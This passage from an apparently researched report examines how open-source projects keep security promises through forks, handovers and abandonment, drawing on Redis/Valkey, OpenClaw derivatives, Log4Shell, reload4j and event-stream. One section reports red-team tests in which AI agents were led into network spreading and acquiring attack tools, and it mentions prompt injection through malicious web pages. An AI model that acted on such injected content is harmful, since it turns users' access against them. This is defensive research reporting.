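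A more serious test came with CVE-2025-49844, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0. It let a logged-in user escape the restrictions on Lua scripts and run any code on the server. The flaw was about 13 years old, so Valkey had copied it from Redis. According to Wiz's *RediShell* (2025), Redis received the report on 16 May 2025, at a hacking contest in Berlin, and published its bulletin on 3 October, 140 days later. Valkey released version 8.0.6 with a fix, also on 3 October. InfoQ's *Redis Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Discovered after 13 Years* (2025) lists fixed versions for two other Valkey lines. The release notes for one of these versions, Valkey 8.1.4, cover three more Lua flaws.

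Valkey released its fixes so quickly that its maintainers probably had advance notice, although they could have adapted Redis's public patches within hours. It is unclear whether Redis had put Valkey, a rival, on its early-notice list. If it had, it did so voluntarily, and a future steward of Redis could stop giving Valkey notice.

Users of commercial services built on Valkey waited longer for the fix. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) listed 6 November as the expected completion date for patching its Valkey service, 34 days after the fix came out. Google rated the risk as low because the service isn't exposed to the internet by default.

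Valkey has since built more of its own security process. The Linux Foundation's page for Valkey Admin, a companion tool, gives a Valkey security address and says the team may warn vendors before it publishes a fix. In February, *Security Advisory* (Nguyen, 2026) listed several flaws under Valkey's own name, with fixes for four release lines of the server. When another serious flaw appeared in May, the Linux distribution Fedora released fixed packages within three days of opening its tracking report, according to *CVE-2026-23479 valkey* (Suckevicz, 2026). Valkey's maintainers had to rebuild these arrangements themselves with the backing of some of the world's largest cloud companies, and a fork run by two volunteers would struggle to do the same.

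### OpenClaw's copies and wrappers

OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks on GitHub by August 2026. If they were active at the rate Zhu and colleagues found, only about 50 would be independent projects. This is a rough guess, since OpenClaw is younger and has attracted more attention than most projects in their sample.

Anyone who maintains one of those forks has many security advisories to keep up with. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published OpenClaw advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. For 130 of them, it could not identify the commit that fixed the flaw, even with a second database. A fork's maintainer would have to search for those fixes by hand or merge a whole new version of OpenClaw, and merging gets harder as the fork diverges.

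Companies that sell products based on OpenClaw have the same problem. The Chinese security company 360 found 23 flaws in OpenClaw and ten derivatives, some of them independent rewrites (360 Vulnerability Research Institute, *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, May 2026). Four were in OpenClaw itself and 19 in the derivatives. The latest version of one business product included an old copy of OpenClaw with an unpatched login bypass. According to 360, makers of such products often get no advance warning, then need time to repackage and test each upstream fix, and their own customisations can delay it further. Tencent may be better placed, since it now has engineers working on OpenClaw's security as well as on its own edition, QClaw.

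The 360 researchers also found new security flaws in features that vendors had added. One product's browser-control tool accepted connections without checking who was making them. 360 sells security services and tested the products with its own AI agent, so it had reason to make the findings sound dramatic, but it reported the flaws to the vendors and to China's national vulnerability databases.

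Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five commercial editions. Most of the editions used different language models, which makes their scores hard to compare. The useful comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's hosted edition, because the researchers ran both on the same model, Kimi K2.5:

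| Type of attack | Success against OpenClaw | Success against KimiClaw |
| - | - | - |
| Spreading to other machines on a network | 8.33% | 66.67% |
| Obtaining outside tools for an attack | 14.29% | 57.14% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and looser runtime controls. That is plausible, but the groups of tests were probably small. The percentages in the first row would fit one success in 12 against eight in 12, and those in the second row would fit one in seven against four in seven. Even so, a vendor's edition can be less safe than the original project, and the MIT licence does nothing to prevent this.

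There is no well-documented case of a fork deliberately switching off OpenClaw's protective defaults. Forkers have less reason to do so because OpenClaw already runs commands without asking and leaves its sandbox off. The known problems in forks come from late updates and careless additions.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw moves in a safer direction without forking OpenClaw. According to its README (NVIDIA, 2026), it installs a fresh copy of OpenClaw inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. NVIDIA says OpenShell denies permissions by default, enforces its rules from outside the agent's process, and keeps a full record of what the agent did. This reverses OpenClaw's most permissive default. Because NemoClaw is a wrapper, it also leaves the maintenance of OpenClaw's code to the upstream project. If the OpenClaw Foundation loosened a setting inside the agent, the sandbox would still apply.

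NVIDIA's own promises about NemoClaw are modest. It accepts private reports of flaws, but provides the software "as is" and leaves users to check the security of anything the software downloads. NemoClaw came out in March 2026 as alpha software that was "not production-ready", and NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* (2026) still described it as an early preview at the end of May. Users also depend on both NVIDIA to maintain the sandbox and OpenClaw's maintainers to keep fixing the agent inside it.

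## What did Log4j show about promises under a long-established foundation?

The foundations behind MCP, goose and OpenClaw are too new to show what happens to a promise over decades. The Apache Software Foundation is old enough, and Log4j is its best-known test. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to log, or record, what they do as they run. In December 2021 attackers began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw that let them run code on a machine by getting it to log a line of text. By then a second group of volunteers within Apache had taken over Log4j, rewritten it and ended support for the original.

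### One name, two programs

Ceki Gülcü wrote the original Log4j, released in 1999. Gülcü later moved to a competing library, Logback, while other volunteers wrote Log4j 2 from scratch to correct faults in the old design. Version 1 had its last release in 2012 and reached its end of life, the date after which a version gets no more fixes, in August 2015. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Logging Services Project Announces Log4j 1 End-Of-Life* (2015) directed users to version 2.

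Log4j kept its owner and name while nearly everything else about it changed, unlike goose, whose code carried on under a new owner after Block gave it away. Apache plainly announced the end of version 1, but only three years after its last release, and many users ignored the notice. Piotr Karwasz, the Apache vice president in charge of logging, writes in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that many teams didn't leave version 1 until the crisis of 2021 pushed them to.

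Those teams had been safe from Log4Shell because version 1 never had the feature that caused it, as the maintainers of reload4j, a fork of version 1, point out. Version 1 had serious flaws of its own, but the people exposed to Log4Shell had followed Apache's advice to upgrade.

### How a line of text became a command

Programs often log text that strangers supply, such as a name typed into a login form. If that text contained a certain pattern of symbols, Log4j 2 treated the pattern as a request to look something up and logged the answer instead. In July 2013 a community member asked for lookups through JNDI, a standard way for Java programs to fetch data and objects from other computers, and supplied the code. The maintainers accepted the code on 18 July, a day after the request, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government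 panel.

An attacker could then type a lookup that pointed to their own server. Log4j would contact that server and could load and run a program from it. The attack needed no password and no action by the user, so the flaw got the maximum severity score of 10.0. Prompt injection exploits a similar weakness in AI agents, which also treat data as instructions.

During the crisis, Volkan Yazıcı, one of the maintainers, wrote that the team disliked the feature but had kept it so that programs relying on it would still work. Such backward compatibility is also a promise to users, and an important one for a library inside thousands of other programs. In this case, keeping that promise made Log4j less safe, because the dangerous feature stayed in the code for more than eight years.

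### Four fixes in eighteen days

The Board reconstructed the sequence from Apache's emails and public records:

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
| - | - |
| 24 November | A security engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reports the flaw to Apache by email |
| 29 and 30 November | Maintainers begin work on fixes in public |
| 5 and 6 December | The fix enters the code, and a trial release follows |
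| 9 December | Details circulate on WeChat, and people on Twitter report attacks |
| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0 and publishes the flaw's CVE number |
| 14 December | A second flaw that lets attackers run code becomes public; version 2.16.0 fixes it |
| 18 December | A flaw that can crash programs becomes public; version 2.17.0 fixes it |
| 28 December | A flaw open to attackers who can edit the logging settings becomes public; version 2.17.1 fixes it |

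Apache kept its promise to respond. The engineer wrote to the published address, the maintainers were working on a fix within five days, and users had a release after 16 days. That is more than twice the seven days MCP now sets for critical bugs, but Redis took 140 days to fix its own flaw rated ten out of ten for severity. Apache's policy set no deadline, but the maintainers intended to produce a patch as quickly as possible and seem to have done so.

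Disclosure went less well. The maintainers judged it impractical to keep the flaw secret until everyone was ready, because so many people used Log4j. They therefore worked in the open but published no advisory until 10 December. For 11 days, anyone who followed the repository closely could have worked out the flaw, while ordinary users had no warning. The company behind the WeChat post had analysed the trial release, and the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone there had found the flaw that way, though it couldn't confirm this. The Board suggested publishing warnings at the same time as public fixes, which would have alerted attackers sooner but also given defenders earlier notice.

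The patches also came, but the first was incomplete and users had to upgrade repeatedly. The Board called the result "patching fatigue". It is still impressive that the maintainers managed four releases, given how hard each one was to produce. Karwasz says that in 2021 they built releases on their own machines and signed them by hand. A full build took hours, tests failed at random, and a late failure meant starting again. Only a handful of people understood the process. Apache had been hosting software for two decades, but one of its most widely used projects still depended on a few volunteers being free in December.

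### The review that nobody had time for

The Board judged Apache's written procedures to be good. Log4j had clear roles for vetting, testing and approving new code, and the maintainers followed them in 2013. But the procedures did not ensure that someone who understood JNDI's security risks reviewed the proposal. The Board concluded that a focused review by such a person could have found the flaw, but that the volunteers had no resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated tests would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive audit might have.

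The Board added that even if someone had found the flaw earlier in a published version, everybody would still have had to upgrade. This is true, but the timing matters because Log4j 2 had no general release until 2014. A reviewer in 2013 could have stopped the feature before most users had it, while a reviewer in 2018 would have faced much the same clean-up as in 2021, though perhaps without attackers already exploiting the flaw.

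Apache gave Log4j a process but no expert to carry it out. No one broke a promise, because no one had promised users a security review of new features. The equivalent in an agent project would be a maintainer who checks that a useful new tool works, then merges it without considering what a malicious web page could make the agent do with it. A charter that requires approval for every change would not prevent that.

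Apache has since hired dedicated staff to help its projects catch bugs before release and respond to incidents, according to The Broodle's *Log4j's Log4Shell vulnerability one year later it's still lurking*, a repost of a Wired article. Foundations usually leave this work to others, and Apache took it on only after a worldwide emergency.

### A fix that millions of downloads still lack

Apache could publish a fix, but it couldn't install it for Log4j's users because it had no list of them. Users often didn't know they had the library because it came inside other products. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. The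 evidence for this is weak, because many organisations don't record such attacks and the Board relied on voluntary reports.

The forecast that vulnerable versions of Log4j would stay in use for a long time has held up well so far. Sonatype, which runs Java's main package registry, Maven Central, counts downloads of versions with the Log4Shell vulnerability. Its figures appear in SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*, Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) and Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026).

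| Period | Share of downloads with Log4Shell | Reported by |
| - | - | - |
| December 2021 | More than 99% | Woollacott |
| 2022 | 40% | SC Media |
| 2024 | 13% | SC Media |
| 2025 | 13% of about 300 million | Sonatype |
| 2026, year's total | Nearly 12% | Woollacott |
| Latest count, December 2026 | 10.3% of about 24.3 million | Woollacott |

The latest count probably covers a single month, because it is about a twelfth of the total for 2025. SC Media describes the 13% for 2024 as a share of active installations, but Sonatype's other figures are for downloads. Automated builds inflate download counts, as they do for AutoGen. Sonatype sells tools for finding outdated components, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Still, it runs the registry and can count downloads directly, and the trend is believable. The vulnerable share fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 and has hardly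 moved since.

Apache published safe versions in December 2021, so the remaining downloads don't reflect badly on it. Other software has the same problem. According to SC Media, Sonatype found in both 2022 and 2023 that 96% of the vulnerable components people downloaded already had a fixed version. Agents that update themselves should do better on this measure, but they accept whatever their current steward sends.

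### Why Apache left version 1 alone

Log4Shell also drew attention to version 1. Researchers reported a flaw in it that could let attackers run code in certain setups, and Apache advised users to upgrade to version 2. But many companies had old programs they couldn't easily change, and some asked Apache to reconsider its decision to end support for version 1.

On 24 December 2021, before the fourth fix was released, the maintainer Ralph Goers sent the project's mailing list five options for version 1, ranging from a notice repeating that it was no longer supported to a full reopening of development. One option in between was a single release, 1.2.18, to repair the build and fix the known flaws, after which work would stop. Christian (2021), another member of the project, preferred to do nothing but was willing to accept the single release. Christian also suggested voting again if at least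 two people committed to the old code by the middle of 2022, since otherwise the project would have to close it down again.

The committee that runs Apache's logging projects chose unanimously to leave version 1 closed. In the announcement of 6 January 2022, Apache Logging Services gave several reasons:

- Version 2 could now read version 1's configuration files, so most programs could simply swap one library for the other.
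- Version 1 had deep faults in how it handled several tasks at once, which could freeze a program.
- Its build system relied on long-outdated versions of Java that the current team couldn't support.
- There was hardly any community left around it, so the committee would have to review every patch, run the releases and support them afterwards.

The committee promised that the code would stay public, and added that anyone could fork it if they respected Apache's trademarks.

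Gülcü (2022) replied that a unanimous vote on such a delicate matter was surprising. Gülcü doubted that version 2 offered a natural path for users of version 1, noted that version 2 also had plenty of bugs, and argued that fixing the critical problems in version 1 would take reasonable effort and help many people. The first release of reload4j came six days after the announcement. Gülcü (2022) announced it in *Release of reload4j version 1.2.8.0* and asked for donations and sponsors. The version number was a typo and was soon corrected to 1.2.18.0.

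reload4j is a drop-in replacement, so a company can swap the old file for the new one without changing or recompiling its own code. Its early releases fixed the flaw that researchers had reported in December and several older ones, including a serious one from 2019. Apache Logging Services' *End of Life* still lists that 2019 flaw among those that Apache will not fix. In September 2023 Apache made the version 1 repository read-only.

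Gülcü was right about the effort, at least for the urgent work, because fixes came out within days. The committee worried mostly about the years afterwards, and there is less evidence about those. reload4j's latest release, 1.2.26, dates from December 2024, and its maintainers promise maintenance "for the foreseeable future". Two years without a release may only mean that a finished program had no new flaws worth fixing. The promise also depends largely on one person and some sponsors, the situation the committee wanted to avoid for itself.

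The weak point in Apache's decision was its rejection of a one-off release. A version 1.2.18 under the original name would have reached people who had never heard of reload4j, and Apache could have published it without committing anyone to further releases. The committee might fairly answer that a new release would have encouraged users to stay on code it considered unsound, but these users had already stayed for six years without encouragement.

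The committee's argument about easy migration has also weakened. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34479*, an entry in a public database of flaws, the bridge that lets programs written for version 1 run on version 2 is now deprecated and will be absent from Log4j 3. Companies that swapped the library without changing their own code will have to change that code if they want to move to Log4j 3. In 2022 the committee described what the software could do at the time, and nothing obliged later maintainers to keep it that way.

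Few forkers have Gülcü's advantage of also running SLF4J, a popular library that passes log messages to whichever logging program a company uses. One SLF4J package connected to version 1 of Log4j, but from version 1.7.35 that package redirects to reload4j. Users who updated the package could therefore get the fork without looking for it. This surely made many systems safer. It also shows how someone who controls one package name can change whose code runs behind another, much as AG2's control of `pyautogen` did for AutoGen users.

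### Money for audits, bounties and maintainers

If Log4j lacked an expert's time in 2013, money might supply it. In May 2022 OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented a mobilisation plan with ten streams of work, costing about $150 million over two years. Two of the streams matched what Log4j had lacked. One would have paid for outside reviews of up to 200 critical projects a year, and the other for a team of experts to help maintainers through emergencies. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware initially pledged a little over $30 million, which would cover only about a fifth of the plan even if they all paid in full.

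Google and Microsoft had already put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, a smaller OpenSSF programme, in February 2022. Its "Alpha" half pays for security work at a few heavily used projects, and "Omega" was meant to use automated tools to search thousands of others for flaws. Early grants went to organisations such as the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation, partly to employ security staff. As at OpenClaw, having a foundation made it easier to use donations to pay staff.

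Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency, through its Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, pays for a bug bounty that covers Log4j and two sister projects. The maintainers have also rebuilt much of what failed them in 2021. By September 2024, according to Karwasz, automated systems built and signed the releases in about half an hour, and anyone could rebuild a release and get an identical result. Only Apache's administrators know the signing key, so signing no longer depends on a volunteer's laptop. The maintainers have written down the project's security model, much of which only a few people knew before.

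The bounty has had the side effect of attracting many poor security reports written with AI. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, Karwasz (ppkarwasz on GitHub, 2026) counted 32 reports from July 2024 to November 2025, three of which led to published vulnerabilities. Then 50 arrived in three months, overwhelmingly written with AI, while users opened only about 20 ordinary bug reports against Log4j. Karwasz estimated that perhaps one security report in twenty described even a minor real problem.

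Karwasz proposed sorting reports quickly into serious and questionable ones, with the second group waiting weeks or months if necessary, and planned to spend no more than a fifth of his Log4j time on the surge of reports. This is sensible, but it is a weaker promise than the project made before, when every report got the same careful treatment. A publicly funded bounty paid people to look for flaws, and AI made the search easier, but the bounty did not add anyone to read the reports. This, rather than a change of steward, weakened the promise.

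Some of the reports were useful, however. By the time Karwasz wrote the longer account for Apache, the total had reached 140 reports and ten published vulnerabilities, so about seven of the ten had come out since November. A project that ignored all AI-written reports would probably have missed some of those vulnerabilities.

Log4j's maintainers still respond to security reports. On 24 August 2026 a researcher publicly reported a way around a filter that Log4j's developers had added in 2017 to block dangerous data. Field Effect's *New research raises questions around Log4j 2 LogEvent deserialization* (2026) says the maintainers reviewed and closed the report within three days, saying that the fault lay in applications that accept untrusted serialized data. Anthropic gave OX Security a similar answer about MCP. Log4j's maintainers can justify that answer better than they could have in 2021,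 because they have since published which risks they take responsibility for and which they leave to the applications.

Two active maintainers still do most of the work on Log4j. Karwasz calls sustainability "the hardest and unsolved problem" and is exploring paid consulting and compliance statements as a source of income. Apache's rule against spending donations on primary development limits what the foundation can do directly. If both maintainers left, Apache would still own the name, its administrators would hold the signing key, and its security team would read incoming reports. Apache could also tell users clearly that support had ended, as it did for version 1, but nobody at the foundation would have a duty to write the next patch.

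## How often are projects abandoned, and what do successors and users do?

Two people do most of the work on Log4j, and few open source projects have even that many. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) found that one developer had made at least half the commits, or recorded changes, in 96.48% of 189.9 million projects. The share was 90.15% before the researchers merged accounts belonging to the same person, so some apparent teams are one programmer with several email addresses. Most of these projects are probably personal experiments that nobody else relies on, which makes studies of popular projects more useful for judging the risk to users.

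### The truck factor

The truck factor, or bus factor, is the number of people whose loss would stall a project. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a common way to estimate it. A program identifies the experts on each file from who created it and who changed it most. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no expert.

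Suppose an agent project has ten files. Ana is the expert on five, Ben on three and Chloe on two.

| Who leaves | Files with no expert | More than half? |
| - | - | - |
| Ana | 5 of 10 | No |
| Ana and Ben | 8 of 10 | Yes |

The truck factor is two. But if Ana had made 60% of the commits, the commit-based method in the World of Code study would give a truck factor of one. Neither method accounts for who holds the passwords. If only Ana can publish the package, Ben and Chloe can write a fix after she leaves but can't send it to existing users. A developer who commits code written by an AI model may also count as an expert on it without understanding it.

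### How many popular projects lose their core developers

The best-known figures come from *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019). The study started with the 500 most-starred GitHub projects in each of six programming languages, then excluded those with incomplete histories, less than two years of activity or no real software. Of the remaining 1,932 projects, 57% had a truck factor of one and 25% had a factor of two.

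Avelino and colleagues counted a project as abandoned once all its truck-factor developers had left. They considered a developer gone after a year without a commit while the project continued. By this test, 315 projects (16%) were abandoned at least once. In 59% of cases, the first abandonment came within two years of the start of development, which is about the age of many agent projects now.

New core developers later revived 128 of the 315 projects, or 41%. In 86% of these recoveries, only one new person joined the core group, so many revived projects probably still depended on very few people. Earlier contributors alone carried out 52% of the recoveries, and newcomers helped with the rest. The other 187 projects, about a tenth of the whole sample, had not recovered when the study ended.

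*Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (Coelho and Valente, 2017) identified 104 failures among GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects, using public notices and a survey that asked developers why they had stopped. The most common reasons were a stronger competitor (27 projects), obsolescence (20), lack of time (18) and lack of interest (18). Google or Apple was the competitor in 12 cases, and independent agent projects face a similar risk from AI companies that release their own agents. Only one project failed because of an acquisition, so acquisitions seem to rarely cause outright failure, although a buyer could still weaken a project's security promises.

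Seventeen survey respondents said they had finished their projects and had no more features to add. That may be true of a small library, but finished code can still contain a flaw that somebody finds years later.

### Why successors struggle to take over

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken over abandoned projects, and 33 replied. Of these, 17 said they stepped in because they were already using the software. The most common help, mentioned by 12, was a friendly, active owner or team.

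Of the 27 people who answered a question about barriers, seven mentioned lack of time and five mentioned difficulty getting access to the main repository. Four mentioned the need to keep old programs working, which is also why Log4j kept a dangerous feature. Another four had met no barriers. These answers probably understate the access problem, because the survey went only to people who had managed to take over a project, not to those who tried to reach an absent owner and gave up.

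Third Bit's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* calls the worst case "succession deadlock". Volunteers are ready to take over, but only the missing maintainer's account can publish to the package registry or administer the repository. PyPI and npm have procedures for such disputes, but these routinely take longer than forking the project. Faster transfers would help honest successors but would also make it easier for an attacker to claim a trusted name.

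A maintainer may also have to stop working on a project after taking a new job. Third Bit gives the example of Apple, which doesn't let most of its staff work on outside open source projects. OpenClaw's founder avoided this because OpenAI agreed to let him keep working on the project.

Coelho and Valente studied how people tried to save the failed projects. In five cases volunteers offered to become core developers, and the owners either didn't answer or didn't accept. Two owners transferred their projects to new maintainers, who then made only minor changes. Some people suggested moving a project from a personal account to an organisation account, which makes it easier to share permissions.

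None of these efforts worked, but that was guaranteed because the researchers had chosen projects that failed. They therefore also examined 348 projects that had nearly stopped, with five or fewer commits in a year. In the following year, 182 failed and 35 showed signs of recovery. Of the recovering projects, 14 had attracted new core developers, two had passed to new maintainers and two had moved to organisation accounts. Recruiting developers while the old maintainer is still involved seems more likely to work than the other two approaches, although the study doesn't show how many projects tried each one.

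Maintainers can start looking for successors early. One maintainer, Woodward, told IT Brew (*The challenge of continuity in open-source development*, 2026) that maintainers constantly encourage contributors and help them build skills, hoping that a small percentage will stay and perhaps take over. Someone eventually took over Woodward's email-testing library.

### What users do when a package is abandoned

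*Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) studied 28,100 npm packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. It counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had said so, or if two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. Under this strict definition, 4,108 packages (15%) became abandoned in those six years. These packages had about as many downloads and stars as the others, so users could not have avoided them by choosing popular software.

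Miller and colleagues estimated from a sample of 60,000 candidate projects that about 283,000 GitHub projects depended directly on one of these packages when it was abandoned. About 78,000 of those projects were still active afterwards. The true exposure was larger, since the researchers had no access to private company code and left out projects that used an abandoned package only through another package.

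The researchers then followed samples of active projects until September 2023, and compared their reactions to abandonment with their reactions to new releases:

| Event | Projects that responded | Average delay among those that did |
| - | - | - |
| Package abandoned | 18% removed it | 13.5 months |
| Ordinary update released | 17% installed it | 10.5 months |
| Security patch released | 44% installed it | 8.5 months |

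The two update rows leave out projects that install new versions automatically. Some projects also stopped work during the study, which lowers all three percentages. Even so, most projects kept the abandoned package. Keeping it can be reasonable if the package is simple and works, but users then have nobody upstream to fix flaws found later.

At any given time, a project was 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainers had announced its end as one whose maintainers had simply stopped (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). If 1% of the projects still using a silently abandoned package removed it in a given month, about 1.6% would do so after an announcement. Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between the projects using the packages, such as age and activity. But maintainers who announce the end may be more likely to recommend a replacement, so the announcement itself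 may not account for the whole difference.

Users of an abandoned package could help each other, for example by publishing instructions for switching to another one. *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2023), a study based on interviews with 33 developers who had dealt with abandoned packages, found that people often don't do this because other work competes for their time. The paper calls this a form of the "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone would benefit if somebody did the work, but each person would rather someone else did it.

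Software could reduce the effort by identifying which abandoned packages matter to a project. *Designing Abandabot* (Miller, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to predict whether losing a particular package would affect a project. In a test with 124 maintainers, its predictions were effective and its explanations useful. An agent's developers might then replace an abandoned package that stores passwords and leave one that formats dates.

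### AI tools and MCP servers

AI projects may become inactive sooner, but the evidence is limited. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools for testing whether AI models keep working when someone alters their inputs. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 had gone 180 days without a commit, and one had been archived. The estimated chance that a tool would still be active was 92% after one year and 30% after five, and the median time before a tool became inactive was 40.6 months. One inactive tool, CleverHans, had more than 6,400 stars.

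The 180-day limit is short. Avelino and colleagues found that 41% of core developers had at some point returned after more than six months without a commit. One developer's break needn't stop a project, but most of these tools are academic, and many may have very small teams. Some of the 22 could well become active again.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 MCP server listings from six online directories in the summer of 2025 and discarded 52.4% as placeholders, idle copies, abandoned projects or other entries of little value. The directories therefore exaggerate how much usable software exists, but many of the discarded projects may never have had any users.

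Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the 8,060 valid servers had been inactive for over a year. This can't be right, because Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, less than a year before data collection ended, and the study excluded projects with no commit in the past 12 months. Their finding that 40.9% had received an update within 90 days is more plausible.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) kept 473 MCP repositories for study and excluded 1,301 that were too small, idle, unpopular or archived. Its filter treated a repository with no open issues as inactive, which would also exclude one whose maintainer had resolved every issue. These counts don't give a survival rate for MCP servers. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that earlier studies don't track how repositories' use of the protocol changes over time.

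Estimates of how many packages are abandoned can depend more on the definition of abandonment than on the software. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted any npm package without a release for a year as abandoned, while acknowledging that this would include small packages that needed no changes. The share it found was about four times what Miller and colleagues found among widely used packages.

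| Study | Test for abandonment or inactivity | Share that met it |
| - | - | - |
| Avelino and colleagues | All core developers gone for a year | 16% of 1,932 popular projects |
| Coelho and Valente | No commits for a year | 13% of 5,000 popular projects |
| *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* | No release for a year | 62% of about 801,000 npm packages |
| Miller and colleagues | A notice, or two silent years after two active ones | 15% of 28,100 widely used npm packages |
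| Owotogbe and colleagues | No commits for 180 days | 79% of 28 AI testing tools |

Health scores, like the one the Agentic AI Foundation publishes for goose, have similar problems. *Individual context-free online community health indicators* (Yehudi, Goble and Jay, 2023) followed 38 projects for a year and found that the same measurement could mean very different things in different projects. It advises against using such numbers to compare projects. But no project in the sample was abandoned, so the study could do little to test whether the scores predict abandonment.

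### Nobody has measured the security promises

These studies measure whether people keep working on code and whether users leave, but maintainers could add features every day without ever reading security reports. No published study appears to compare fix times or security practices before and after a handover, so nobody knows how often new maintainers keep their predecessors' promises.

The closest work may be *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (2024), which tests whether Debian packages that change maintainers are more likely to be "underproduced", meaning they get too little upkeep for how much people rely on them. This test could reveal a general decline after a handover, but not whether a new maintainer still answered reports within 14 days or kept a protective setting on.

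Researchers could start with the 128 revived projects that Avelino and colleagues identified, and compare how long flaws took to fix when they were reported before and after the change of maintainer. They would also need similar projects that kept their maintainers, since fix times may be changing across all projects. The main difficulty would be finding enough cases. In six years, only 442 of the 28,100 packages in the npm study had both a recorded vulnerable release and a release that fixed it. Most handovers would therefore lack a recorded flaw from before the change, after it, or both.

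Many previous maintainers may also have promised very little. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (Mens and Decan, 2024) summarises research which found that maintainers in four package registries seldom copied fixes back to earlier major versions, even widely used ones. A successor who supports only the newest version may be continuing the usual practice.

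### How to end a project properly

Maintainers who can't continue can still keep a promise to tell users before the fixes stop. A good notice gives the last date for security fixes and names a replacement. The maintainers can then archive the repository, which makes it read-only and puts a banner on its GitHub page. This takes little time. Miller and colleagues recommend that a departing maintainer's final act be an explicit notice.

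Users who install software from a package registry may never visit the project's GitHub page, so npm lets maintainers attach a deprecation message that appears during installation. Since 2025, PyPI has let owners mark a project as archived. Even so, according to research that Mens and Decan cite, 27% of npm packages that use other packages depend directly on at least one deprecated release. Among packages with a deprecated release, 31% offer no replacement release, so their users have to find a different package.

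Departing maintainers could also contact the affected projects directly. Miller and colleagues estimated that, on average, only 19 active public projects depend directly on each abandoned package, few enough to write to individually. But these projects are hard to find because GitHub's list of dependants mixes them with thousands of inactive or indirect ones.

Another option, which Mens and Decan recommend, is to give the project to a group of volunteers who look after abandoned packages. A successor still needs vetting, because attackers have posed as helpful volunteers to take over projects from tired maintainers.

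The retirement of Ingress NGINX shows both the value and the limits of clearly announcing a project's end. This widely used program directs outside web traffic to software running on Kubernetes. In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that maintainers would provide best-effort support until March 2026, then stop all releases, bug fixes and security updates. For years, only one or two people had developed the program, in their spare time, and a plan to build a successor, InGate, had not attracted enough help either. The project directed users to Gateway API, a newer standard for managing traffic, and to other programs that do the same job.

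Users got an end date, a reason and alternatives to switch to, which is much more than most abandoned projects provide. But four months is a short time for a large company to replace the program that handles all its incoming traffic. Existing installations would also keep working after March, so a company that missed the announcement might not notice anything wrong until an attacker found a new flaw. Ingress NGINX had too few maintainers despite the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's security requirements and many wealthy members.

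An abandoned agent may still hold its user's passwords and have permission to send email, so its last notice should also tell users how to withdraw that access. Maintainers who control the update channel could publish a final version that requires approval before every command, which would give some protection to users who never read the notice.

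## How have new owners and maintainers turned trusted software against its users?

An abandoned project leaves its users with flaws that nobody fixes. A few projects have instead passed to people who used the software to attack its users. Whoever holds a package name, signing key or domain can send code to everyone who trusts it, so a hostile new steward doesn't have to break in.

An attack with a stolen password differs from a handover because the project keeps its steward. On 31 March 2026, someone got into the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, and added a malicious component to two releases. Google's Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, place the attack between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC. The project's real maintainers were still there to regain control.

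### A stranger who offered to help

event-stream is a small JavaScript library for handling streams of data. In 2018 it had more than two million downloads a week, according to iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*, but its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. In September someone calling themselves right9ctrl emailed to offer to take over, and Tarr agreed. The newcomer received full publishing rights on npm, and Tarr later had none himself, as Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) recounts.

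On 9 September the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that added a second package containing code to steal cryptocurrency. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the theft worked only inside Copay, a wallet app, and only against accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Snyk counted eight million downloads before the code was discovered, but nearly all of them did the downloader no harm. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that several had.

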